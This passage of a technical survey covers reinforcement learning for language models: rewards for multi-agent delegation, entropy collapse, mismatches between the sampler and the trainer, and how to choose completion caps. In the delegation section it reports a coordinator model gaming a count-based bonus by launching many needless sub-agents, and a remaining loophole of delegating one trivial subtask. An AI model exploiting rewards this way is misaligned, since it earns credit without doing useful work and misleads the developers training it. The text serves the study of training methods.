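If all the agents on a team share the final reward, training reinforces any useless sub-agents when the team succeeds and discourages any excellent ones when it fails. To avoid this, Gandhi and colleagues score each agent separately. *Kimi K2.5* instead describes updating only the coordinating model. Its sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the update treats what they return like the output of any other tool.

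The table shows two cases with a coordinator and two sub-agents, A and B. In the first, B fails but the team still gets the right answer. In the second, both sub-agents succeed but the coordinator combines their results incorrectly. The calculations assume a baseline of 0.6 and λ = 0.4. For the coordinator-only method, they include only the outcome reward.

| Case | Agent | Shared final reward | Separate rewards | Coordinator only |
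|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team succeeds, B fails | Coordinator | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Team succeeds, B fails | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | No update |
| Team succeeds, B fails | B | 0.4 | −0.6 | No update |
| Team fails, A and B succeed | Coordinator | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Team fails, A and B succeed | A | −0.6 | 0.4 | No update |
| Team fails, A and B succeed | B | −0.6 | 0.4 | No update |

Separate rewards assign blame correctly in both cases, but they require a way to check every subtask. In the crafting game, a program can check whether a sub-agent made the item. For long documents and web research, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, another language model, as the judge. The method therefore departs from a pure outcome reward, and the judge's mistakes become errors in the reward.

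Rewarding sub-agents separately helped in the game, where the checks were exact. Models trained this way solved 89% of medium tasks, compared with 79% for models whose sub-agents received the top-level reward. Without equal weighting of the levels, the figures were 75% and 61%, respectively.

A separate reward for sub-agents measures whether each one completed its subtask, but not whether the subtask was necessary. When the delegation bonus was based on the number of sub-agents that succeeded rather than the share, the model launched more and more of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after step 40. Using the share kept a 50-step run stable, but it leaves a smaller loophole, because a coordinator can still earn the full bonus by delegating one trivial subtask.

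Freezing the sub-agents avoids crediting them wrongly and removes the need to judge their work during the update. The Kimi team argues that a correct final answer does not prove that every sub-agent worked well, and that training all of them together is unstable. But frozen sub-agents never learn from the jobs the coordinator gives them. The coordinator can also still be penalized unfairly, because it loses reward for a sensible plan when a sub-agent makes a mistake.

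Early in training, the coordinator tended to do everything itself. The developers added one reward for creating sub-agents and another for the share of subtasks completed. The second reward discouraged the coordinator from creating sub-agents needlessly. The developers reduced both rewards to zero during training, so eventually only the result of the whole task counted.

They also set the budget in what they call critical steps, which count the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the coordinator takes 1 step and three parallel sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage uses 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 in total. Splitting the 30-step job into two parallel jobs of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding sub-agents to do trivial work does not reduce it. This budget limits waiting time, but a team can stay within it while using many tokens.

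Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, with a team of sub-agents and 60.6% alone. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the team raised its score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from having more room for context, since a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when the window filled scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the team.

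No controlled experiment has compared the two approaches. Separate rewards seem better when a program can check subtasks with little computation. When only the final result can be checked, freezing the sub-agents at least prevents training from reinforcing the wrong behavior in them.

### Teaching delegation by example

Sandlund's October 2026 paper tests how well a model can perform with very little text in its context. Each agent has a limit of 8,000 tokens and two tools. One reads a chosen stretch of a document, and the other gives a subtask to a fresh copy of the model.

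Untrained models used these tools badly. Some tried to read a whole document that exceeded the limit, or passed the original question unchanged to a sub-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better but created very large trees of sub-agents, which cost more than $300 for 100 questions.

Sandlund therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on synthetic demonstrations of good delegation. For questions where order does not matter, such as counting, the agent repeatedly splits the document in half until each piece is short enough to read, then combines the answers. For questions about something that changes through the document, each agent reads one stretch, updates a running record and passes it to the next. The demonstrations show each agent what to write, so the earlier agents do not need a final reward passed back to them.

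The table compares this model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received each document whole in a one-million-token context window. The test, OOLONG-synth, requires totals and comparisons across many short entries. A perfect score is 1.

| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model, 8,000 per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.606 |
| 20,000 | 0.666 | 0.540 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.535 |
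| 80,000 | 0.539 | 0.561 |
| 160,000 | 0.556 | 0.464 |
| 320,000 | 0.479 | 0.470 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. It does at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, but at 160,000 it scores 9 points lower. Each score rests on 30 questions, so one question can change it by more than 3 points. Still, the demonstrations used documents of at most 14,000 tokens, so the model applied what it had learned to documents more than 20 times as long.

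On RULER, an easier test that mostly involves finding or tracking information, GPT-5.4 stayed near 0.95 at every length, while the fine-tuned model fell from 0.949 to 0.858. Most of that drop came from two kinds of question. One was finding the most common words, where the model's score fell from 1.00 to 0.18 because agents passed on incomplete counts and the omissions accumulated.

Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, with a language model judging each sub-agent as in Gandhi and colleagues' method. Results varied widely, and the model settled on simpler strategies that lowered its overall performance. Gandhi and colleagues also used a noisy judge on long documents and raised the average score to 0.32, compared with 0.20 for a single agent, so the judge's noise cannot be the whole explanation. Their agents could delegate through ordinary Python code, which the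 model already knew how to write, whereas Sandlund's model had to learn an unfamiliar way to work from the demonstrations.

Sandlund suspects that the baseline added to the variance. Under Gandhi and colleagues' rule, if top-level agents average a reward of 0.2, a sub-agent that completes its subtask gets an advantage of 0.8, even if almost any attempt would have succeeded. Running several sub-agents on the same subtask and comparing them would remove this error. But this would multiply the number of rollouts, and Sandlund lacked the computing power to try it.

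## Why training runs become unstable

A reinforcement learning run can stall or break down even with an accurate verifier and a capable model. At least four different problems can occur, and each needs its own remedy, though engineers tend to call any of them a collapse.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| No learning signal | Most groups have equal rewards, so their advantages are zero | Many equal-reward groups, small gradients, flat reward |
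| Loss of entropy | The model puts nearly all its probability on a few responses | Entropy near zero, near-identical rollouts, flat validation accuracy |
| Numerical divergence | The software that writes rollouts and the software that trains on them disagree about token probabilities | A widening gap between the two sets of probabilities, then jumps in the gradient |
| Drift in response length | Length changes without making the answers better | Length or truncation rises or falls while accuracy does not improve |

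### Reading the logs

None of these signs is conclusive alone. *ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using groups of 8 and a completion cap of 2,048 tokens. In 45% of the groups, all eight rollouts received the same reward, which gave GRPO no signal to learn from. These groups wasted computation but didn't stop the run, and the model still improved from 5.7% to 13.0% on four mathematics tests.

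Response length drifted in two of their other runs, one using Dr. GRPO and the other averaging the loss over all the tokens in a batch, as *DAPO* does. The share of rollouts that hit the cap rose from about 7% to 46% in one run and 47% in the other. Meanwhile, the rollouts that did finish shortened from about 670 tokens to 495, so anyone who tracked only those would have thought responses were getting shorter. On the test problems, truncated answers were right less than 2% of the time, compared with 14% for finished ones.

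Both variants drop GRPO's division by each rollout's length, which should have discouraged long wrong answers. *DAPO* reports that averaging over tokens made length grow more healthily. The two runs that drifted used one random seed each, so they don't refute that result, but they show that a run can still drift after the division is changed.

Sudden spikes can be harmless. In Yu and colleagues' main method, the gradient norm, a measure of the size of an update, reached an average of 1,387 across three runs and fell to 0.06 one update later. The software limited the damage by scaling any gradient with a norm above 1 down to a norm of 1. A collapse, by contrast, is a fall from which the run does not recover.

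*DAPO* found that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and it recommends monitoring accuracy together with response length and entropy. Very high entropy is a warning sign because it often comes with gibberish.

### How rewarding likely answers narrows the search

For one token position, entropy is

H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.056. *No Free Lunch* (2025) averages this quantity over all positions and problems to get the entropy of the model. The number e^H is roughly how many options the model is choosing among, 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

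Suppose a model has three ways to approach a problem and one adjustable score for each. The table shows one update along the exact gradient of the expected reward, with a step size of 1.

| Approach | Before | After, if A and C are right | After, if only C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| B | 30.0% | 22.8% | 30.2% |
| C | 10.0% | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

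In the middle column, C becomes less likely even though it always gives the right answer, because the model samples A six times as often and A therefore receives six times as much reinforcement. In the last column, an unlikely approach earns the reward and entropy rises. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) states the general rule that entropy falls when likely responses earn the reward and rises when unlikely ones do. Entropy usually falls for a capable model, because its likely answers are mostly right.

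Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the consequences in eleven models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell almost to zero while validation performance rose, along the curve

R = −a × e^H + b

where R is performance and a and b are fitted constants. When entropy runs out, e^H is 1 and performance can rise no further than b − a. In the first 200 updates, a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula fits these two figures well. If entropy starts at 0.3 and ends at 0, a 73% drop should bring 76% of the gain.

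If the relation holds, a model that starts with little entropy has little room to improve. *Ring-lite* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Ling Team, gives some support for this. The developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. After three passes over the solutions, reinforcement learning raised the average score by 11.0 points to 54.3%. After nine passes, entropy was lower and reinforcement learning raised the score by only 0.1 points to 51.0%. However, the developers' own model still gained 7.9 points from reinforcement learning after nine passes.

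### Giving unlikely tokens more room

PPO's clipping makes the narrowing worse. With the usual upper limit, the incentive to raise a token's probability disappears once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.01 loses that incentive at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching the limit. *DAPO* found that the tokens held back by the upper limit mostly had probabilities below 0.2.

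Its remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. The token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128. The limit applies anew to each batch of rollouts, so these increases compound. Going from 0.01 to 0.10 takes at least 13 batches under the old limit and 10 under the new one. With Clip-Higher, entropy stopped collapsing, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 36% to 38%.

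Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates from the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Their Clip-Cov method removes some of those tokens from the update, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to them. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, the methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

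### Whether low entropy causes the plateau

Raising entropy may not improve performance, even when a curve links the two. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does on Qwen3-8B. For the first 500 updates, one run used plain GRPO, a second added an entropy bonus to the loss, and a third added one to the reward. All three then continued with plain GRPO for another 500 updates. Both bonuses raised entropy while they were in use, but neither led to higher final accuracy.

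The experiment shows only that extra entropy early in training is not enough. A bonus that continued throughout training, or one aimed at particular tokens, might still help, although Clip-Cov and KL-Cov did not clearly help in the same study either. On Qwen3-8B, *DAPO*'s method averaged 61.9% on five tests, compared with 58.0% for Clip-Cov and 61.1% for KL-Cov.

Jia and colleagues attribute instability to the strength of the updates on problems the model can already solve. Their method, reward budgeting, gives each problem a fixed total reward of 1, which its correct rollouts share. The budget is an amount of reward, not tokens. A rollout's advantage is its share minus the group average, without division by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts in a group of 8.

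| Correct rollouts | Reward budgeting: correct, wrong | GRPO: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, −0.13 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.13, −0.13 | 1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.02, −0.13 | 0.38, −2.65 |

Under GRPO, the gap between correct and wrong rollouts is the same whether one or seven are correct. Under reward budgeting, the gap shrinks from 1 when one is correct to 0.14 when seven are, so a nearly solved problem has little further influence on the model.

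Adding reward budgeting raised Qwen3-8B's average from 59.9% to 66.5% with GRPO and from 61.9% to 66.6% with *DAPO*'s method. Entropy mostly fell at the same time, which is good evidence that a run can improve without preserving entropy. The individual gains are less certain. For example, the 10-point gain over GRPO on AIME 2024 is three of the 30 problems.

### When two programs disagree about the same token

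Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute updates with another, such as Megatron or FSDP. Both load the same model, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The updates are therefore computed as if the rollouts were sampled from the training program's probabilities, although they were sampled from the generation program's.

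Small differences compound over a long rollout. If the training program gives each token 0.999 times the probability that the sampler gave it, the ratio for a rollout of 10,000 tokens is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

In the worst case, where every error is in the same direction, the training program would assign the rollout a probability about 22,000 times lower than the sampler did. Independent errors of 0.1% in random directions mostly cancel, and would typically change the ratio between the two probabilities for the whole rollout by around 10%.

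Real errors are sometimes far larger than 0.1%. *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Ling Team's Ring-linear models, describes tokens to which the sampler gave a probability of 1 and the training program a probability of 0. The mismatch gets worse over long outputs because errors accumulate. It also gets worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts, because the two programs may choose different experts.

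The textbook correction, importance weighting, multiplies each rollout's update by its ratio. This is correct on average but useless at this length, because one rollout could count 22,000 times as much as another. Practical methods therefore work token by token. For example, if the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.05 and the training program gave it 0.50, the token's ratio is 10. The table shows how heavily each method weights that token's advantage in the update.

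| Method | Weight if the advantage is positive | Weight if it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the sampler's probabilities | 1 | 1 |
| PPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Importance weight truncated at 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Kimi K2.5*'s masking | 0 | 0 |

Many training libraries recompute the old probabilities with the training program, as in the first row. The ratio then starts at 1, which removes the mismatch from the calculation but leaves it in the data. PPO's clipping fails in one direction, because a token with a negative advantage has ten times too much effect on the update. Truncation caps the weight, at 3 in Yu and colleagues' work, but keeps every token in the update.

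*Kimi K2.5* sets a token's gradient to zero if the logarithm of the ratio falls outside a fixed interval, whatever the sign of the advantage. The Kimi team calls this essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls, though a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence than the developer's judgment.

The evidence for truncated weights is better but less specific. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three losses on an 8-billion-parameter model. CISPO, which uses truncated weights, and GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole rollout, both reached a much higher estimated ceiling than *DAPO*'s loss. But the sampler could be up to eight updates behind the trainer, so the losses had to correct for outdated rollouts as well as rounding, and the comparison does not separate the two.

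Han and colleagues removed the mismatch at its source by feeding the same input to both programs, comparing the intermediate results layer by layer, and fixing each discrepancy. Some fixes replaced 16-bit numbers with 32-bit ones where precision had been lost, and others made both programs use the same attention code or break ties between experts in the same way. Aligning each module made training more stable and efficient. They could then use the sampler's own probabilities in PPO's ratio, which gave higher rewards late in training than recomputing them.

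Khatri and colleagues tested one such fix in isolation. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the estimated maximum share of validation problems solved from 0.52 to 0.61. This is the clearest evidence that small numerical differences limit what a run can achieve. Aligning the two programs' calculations seems the better first step because it removes the error instead of limiting its effects, but developers have to repeat the work for each new architecture and software change.

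### Batches that vary in length

The number of tokens in an update also affects stability. Suppose one batch has 100 rollouts averaging 2,000 tokens, and the next has 100 averaging 8,000. If the loss sums over tokens, the second update can be four times as large at the same learning rate. If it averages over tokens, each token in the second batch counts a quarter as much. AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so it cancels a constant factor of four but reacts too slowly to cancel a sudden one.

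In the runs described in *Ring-lite*, response length swung widely from one update to the next, the gradients spiked, and the reward then collapsed. The developers' remedy, C3PO, fixes the number of tokens in every optimization step at 409,600. The model writes its rollouts in full and the software computes their advantages as usual. It then selects rollouts until their combined length reaches the budget, discards any excess tokens, and computes

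loss = −(1 / 409,600) × (sum of the selected tokens' clipped objectives)

Each selected token now has the same weight in every update, whatever the lengths of the rollouts.

*Ring-lite* reports that lengths, gradients, rewards and processing speed were steadier than under GRPO, both for its own model and for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It is hard to say how much of this came from the fixed budget, because the developers also chose starting checkpoints with higher entropy and added an entropy term to the loss. Swings in length may also be an early symptom of a failing run, in which case holding the token count constant would solve only part of the problem.

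With a fixed token budget, each update also relies on fewer rewards as answers get longer. The verifier gives each rollout one reward, and the budget holds about 205 rollouts of 2,000 tokens but only 51 of 8,000.

### Comparing recipes at scale

Most of these remedies come from separate projects with different models and data. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing them under common conditions. For each recipe they fitted

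R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of held-out problems solved, R₀ its starting value and C the computation used. A is the ceiling, C_mid the computation at which the model has made half its gain, and B the steepness of the curve.

Under this formula, short trials can mislead because the recipe that leads early may later fall behind. Suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at 0.30 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its halfway point after 3,000. The first leads 0.41 to 0.38 after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 0.54 to 0.50 after 10,000.

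The type of loss and the numerical precision changed the performance ceiling. Loss averaging, problem order, length penalties and advantage scaling mainly changed how fast the model approached it. For example, GRPO performed about as well with division by the standard deviation as without it. These runs limited length mainly by interrupting long reasoning and asking for an answer, so the result does not contradict the collapses researchers have seen when combining this division with a length penalty.

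The recommended recipe, ScaleRL, combines CISPO, the 32-bit last layer and several other existing techniques. Khatri and colleagues used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second. ScaleRL's estimated ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of four published recipes, including the one in *DAPO*. Some of the design choices they tried made training unstable only after 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which is more than many academic groups can devote to a single test. Model size mattered more than any of these choices. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

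### Reproducing failures in smaller models

When a large run fails after weeks, repeating it to find the cause takes a lot of computing time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, built smaller stand-ins for mixture-of-experts models. They grouped similar experts, kept the most frequently used one from each group, and left the rest of the model unchanged. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they kept 16 of 256 experts per layer. One training step then took 12 minutes on 64 of Huawei's AI processors instead of 50 minutes on 512, a 33-fold reduction in processor time.

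They then introduced two faults on purpose, in both the full Qwen3-30B-A3B and a smaller version with 48 of its 128 experts. First, they lowered the numerical precision with which the sampler computed its probabilities. In both models, the gap between sampler and trainer shifted and the KL divergence rose. Second, they switched off the updates to the model while everything else kept running, and reward stagnated in both models. On a reward chart, this bug looks the same as a lack of learning signal, but the groups still contain both right and wrong answers.

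Wang and colleagues count a fault as reproduced if the measurements move in the same direction over time, even by different amounts. By that standard, the small models are useful for confirming a suspected bug and checking a repair. Finding an unknown bug is harder because the pruned model may fail in ways the full model does not. With 48 experts, accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 93.5% to 48.0%. The fault tests also used those word problems, which need only short answers, so they did not show whether a small model reproduces errors that build up over tens of thousands of tokens.

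## How large the budget must be for a given base model

When a run has no learning signal, the completion cap may simply be too short for the base model. A cap of 8,000 tokens is generous if the model usually solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and far too tight if it needs 30,000. Wachi and colleagues express this as the relative budget,

ξ = H / E[T]

where H is the completion cap and E[T] is the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach a correct solution. In the two cases above, ξ is 4 and about 0.27. Each problem has its own average, so a single cap gives every problem a different relative budget.

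### Three regimes

In the theory, a rollout that reaches a correct solution after T tokens earns

R = H − T + 1 if T ≤ H, otherwise 0

Under a cap of 16,000 tokens, a solution reached after 6,000 tokens receives a reward of 10,001, and one reached after 15,000 receives 1,001. Like a length penalty, this reward favors early solutions.

Wachi and colleagues prove how many fresh rollouts are enough to guarantee that an update improves the model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

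rollouts needed = H / (√κ × c₀ × σ)

Here κ limits how far one update may move the model, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and c₀ is the chance that a rollout beats the average reward by √κ standard deviations. The relative budget determines both c₀ and σ.

| Regime | ξ | c₀ | σ | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | Far below 1 | f(ξ) | H × √f(ξ) | 1 / (√κ × f(ξ)^1.5) |
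| Balanced | Around 1 | Constant | H | 1 / √κ |
| Ample | Far above 1 | Constant | H / ξ | ξ / √κ |

The function f(ξ) is roughly the chance of finding a solution within ξ times the average time. In the deficient regime, successes are rare, and the number of rollouts needed grows without limit as ξ approaches 0. In the ample regime, nearly every rollout succeeds, and the rewards differ little relative to the cap. Updates also have to be smaller there, so the number of rollouts needed grows roughly as ξ². Doubling ξ from 2 to 4, for example, takes about four times as many rollouts.

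These results assume that the average solution time is finite and that the spread of solution times is proportional to it. They also assume that very early solutions become rarer at a polynomial rate, not an exponential one, and that the verifier makes no mistakes. In the balanced regime, success and failure are each assumed to have at least some minimum probability.

### One problem under five caps

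Suppose a model's solution times follow a gamma distribution with shape 4 and a mean of 8,000 tokens. This is the pattern that results if the model needs four insights in a row, each arriving at random after 2,000 tokens on average. The chance of a solution within the cap is

p = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = H / 2,000

We calculated this table for groups of eight rollouts and a right-or-wrong reward, a case that Wachi and colleagues leave open. GRPO can learn from a group only if it is mixed, meaning that it contains both successes and failures.

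| Cap | ξ | Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average tokens per rollout | Mixed groups per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 2% | 14% | 1,991 | 8.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 14% | 71% | 3,850 | 23.0 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 57% | 99% | 6,437 | 19.2 |
| 12,000 | 1.5 | 85% | 73% | 7,534 | 12.1 |
| 16,000 | 2 | 96% | 29% | 7,881 | 4.6 |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, all eight rollouts fail in most groups, and with 16,000, all eight succeed in most groups. When all eight are correct, the theory's own reward would still rank them by speed, so a large budget would weaken its training signal less than that of a right-or-wrong reward.

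The 4,000-token cap produces more mixed groups per million tokens than the 8,000-token cap because its rollouts are shorter. But its successful rollouts average only 2,900 tokens, compared with 5,200 under the larger cap. Training with the smaller cap would reinforce unusually short solutions and discourage the longer reasoning that the model normally needs.

For a right-or-wrong reward, the example suggests a relative budget of around 1 or a little less. But it assumes that the model always succeeds if it has enough tokens. If half of all rollouts made a mistake that extra tokens could not fix, the success rate under the 16,000-token cap would be 48%, and 99% of groups would be mixed. A large cap would then use more tokens but would not weaken the signal.

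### Testing the theory on three models

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory without training any models. They took 20 problems from the test sets of GSM8K and MATH-500 and collected 100 attempts at each problem from each of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the lengths of the correct attempts, then computed what the rewards would have been under length caps from 0.1 to 4 times that average.

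Rewards hardly varied below a ratio of about 0.8. The signal appeared near 1, and reward variance was highest at about 1.5 to 2.0, above the 1.0 to 1.4 that the gamma model had predicted. Gamma curves fitted the lengths from Llama and Phi well, but Qwen's lengths had two peaks, possibly because it sometimes recalled a memorized solution.

The way they measured the average may explain part of the gap. Each attempt could use at most 1,024 tokens, and only correct attempts counted, so the average omits solutions that needed more tokens. In the gamma example, measuring under an 8,000-token cap would give an average of 5,200 tokens and a ratio of 1.5, although the true ratio is 1. The bias is probably small for GSM8K, whose solutions are short, and larger for MATH-500.

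They then trained Llama and Qwen with GRPO for 500 updates, with a separate run for each cap. Final accuracy was negligible at ratios far below 1, rose sharply near 1 and leveled off above about 1.5. They conclude that a ratio of 1.5 to 2.0 is best.

A missing learning signal cannot by itself explain the negligible accuracy, because a model that learns nothing should keep its starting accuracy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *DUET* that the same Llama model scored 60.3% on GSM8K before reinforcement learning. Either training under a short cap ruined the model, or the cap also applied during testing and cut off its answers. If the cap cut off answers during testing, part of the sharp rise near 1 only shows that answers had begun to fit within the cap.

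### Problems with no finite average

The theory sets T to infinity for a rollout that never reaches a correct solution. If a model fails a problem every time, E[T] is infinite and ξ is 0 under any cap. Wachi and colleagues exclude such problems, arguing that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more efficient at problems they can already solve.

Taken literally, the theory applies only to problems that the model always solves eventually, because the average is infinite if even 1% of rollouts end in a wrong answer however many tokens are available. Averaging over only the correct attempts gives a finite number but doesn't show how often the model fails, so the success rate has to be reported alongside the ratio of the cap to the average. For example, if only 1% of rollouts follow the gamma pattern and the rest never succeed, the measured average is still 8,000 tokens. A cap of 16,000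 then looks ample at a ratio of 2, but only 7% of groups of eight are mixed.

A finite number of attempts also cannot prove that a problem is unsolvable. After 128 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. Using more rollouts per problem increased the share of validation problems that the model solved at least once in several tries, although its average accuracy fell. The model could not have learned from groups of rollouts with no successes, so it must have solved some of these problems during training.

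Other remedies for models with almost no successes change the starting model or the training problems instead of the cap.

### Choosing a cap by doubling it

A practical rule from Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, avoids estimating E[T]. It picks the smallest cap B for which doubling the cap raises accuracy by no more than a factor of 1.2:

accuracy at 2B ≤ 1.2 × accuracy at B

In the gamma example, going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raises accuracy by a factor of 1.7, so 8,000 is too small. The smallest cap that satisfies the rule is about 11,600 tokens, a relative budget of 1.45. This is close to the range Wachi and colleagues recommend, although the rule was designed for right-or-wrong rewards. The rule fails on problems the model never solves, because zero accuracy satisfies it at every cap.

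Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy mathematics problems under caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained at 4,000 did best when tested at 4,000, but gained nothing when its test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. When tested at 16,000, the model trained at that length did worse than the one trained at 8,000, which they attribute to noisier gradients over long rollouts. The rule also selects 8,000 here. Training on hard problems under the 8,000 cap shortened the model's responses and made it try fewer alternative solutions, so they raised the cap to 16,000 when they moved on to medium and hard problems. The final model scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5%.

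The drawback of a long cap can disappear with more computation. When Khatri and colleagues raised the generation length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, early progress slowed but final performance was higher. A developer with only enough compute for a short run may therefore do better with the smaller cap.

### Dividing a fixed supply of tokens

The number of tokens generated in training is

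tokens = updates × problems per update × rollouts per problem × average length

so a longer cap leaves fewer tokens for the other three. Khatri and colleagues varied rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total per update fixed, and found almost no difference. Over a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048, Cheng and colleagues found that the best number rises with the total number of rollouts a developer can afford and then levels off.

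Both of these studies gave every problem the same number of rollouts. DUET, the method of Hu and colleagues, varies the number and also decides when to stop each rollout, under one token budget B per update. It treats the noise in the update as the sum of s²/n over all problems, where n is a problem's number of rollouts and s measures how much their contributions to the gradient differ. Minimizing this noise while the sum of n × L equals B, where L is the problem's average rollout length, gives

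n = s / √(λ × L)

The software adjusts λ, a price on tokens, until the budget is used up.

Suppose two problems with equal s share 60,000 tokens, and each rollout takes 2,000 tokens on one problem and 8,000 on the other. If both problems get the same number of rollouts, each gets 6. DUET gives 10 to the short problem and 5 to the long one, which lowers the noise by 10%. If the long problem's s were twice as large, DUET would give each problem 6. DUET estimates s from earlier updates, so a problem whose rollouts all keep failing gets fewer of them, falling toward the minimum.

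During generation, the software checks for an answer in the required format and stops the rollout shortly after one appears. It also sets a length threshold at about the 80th percentile of recent rollouts. It stops most rollouts that pass this threshold without an answer and excludes them from the update. A random 5% continue, and each of these counts 20 times in the update so that slow solutions keep their weight on average. The threshold is based on recent rollouts for all problems, so a hard problem with long solutions can have too few tokens while most others have enough.

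The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, then GSM8K. The full budget is 8 rollouts per problem, and all runs had a cap of 3,072 tokens.

| Base model | GRPO, full budget | DUET, half budget | DUET, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.8%, 78.0% | 62.1%, 84.0% | 61.6%, 84.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5%, 90.1% | 76.7%, 92.3% | 78.2%, 93.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.4%, 75.7% | 44.5%, 72.8% | 45.6%, 75.9% |

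At half budget, DUET trained 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast as full-budget GRPO. Both Qwen models improved clearly, but Llama lost 2.9 points on GSM8K. For Qwen3-1.7B at half budget, uneven allocation alone raised MATH-500 accuracy from 56.4% to 61.7%, early stopping alone raised it to 61.3%, and combining them raised it only slightly further, to 62.1%. Early stopping accounted for more of the time saved. Hu and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint on the test sets, which inflates every method's scores.

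### Sequential rollout allocation

DUET fixes the number of rollouts before any results for the current update are available. Sequential allocation uses the first few results to determine whether to continue sampling. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) samples each problem in rounds until it has enough correct and incorrect rollouts or reaches a limit of 32. It then trains on four of them, balanced between correct and incorrect where possible, and uses the success rate of the whole pool as the baseline.

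If a rollout succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p rollouts on average. In the gamma example, this average is 53 rollouts and about 105,000 tokens under the 2,000-token cap, but fewer than 2 rollouts and about 11,000 tokens under the 8,000-token cap. When the cap causes the failures, raising it takes far fewer tokens than sampling more rollouts.

On four mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 47.6% with this method, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with 4 rollouts per problem and 47.3% with 16. Each update took 2.8 times as long as with 4 rollouts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.6% and updates took 1.6 times as long. Xiong and colleagues removed every problem that the base model failed in all 16 preliminary attempts, so the results provide little evidence about problems the model almost never solves.

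Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, take the opposite approach and abandon problems that look hopeless or too easy. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the chance that a group of k rollouts will end up mixed after n identical results is

(k − n) / (k + 1)

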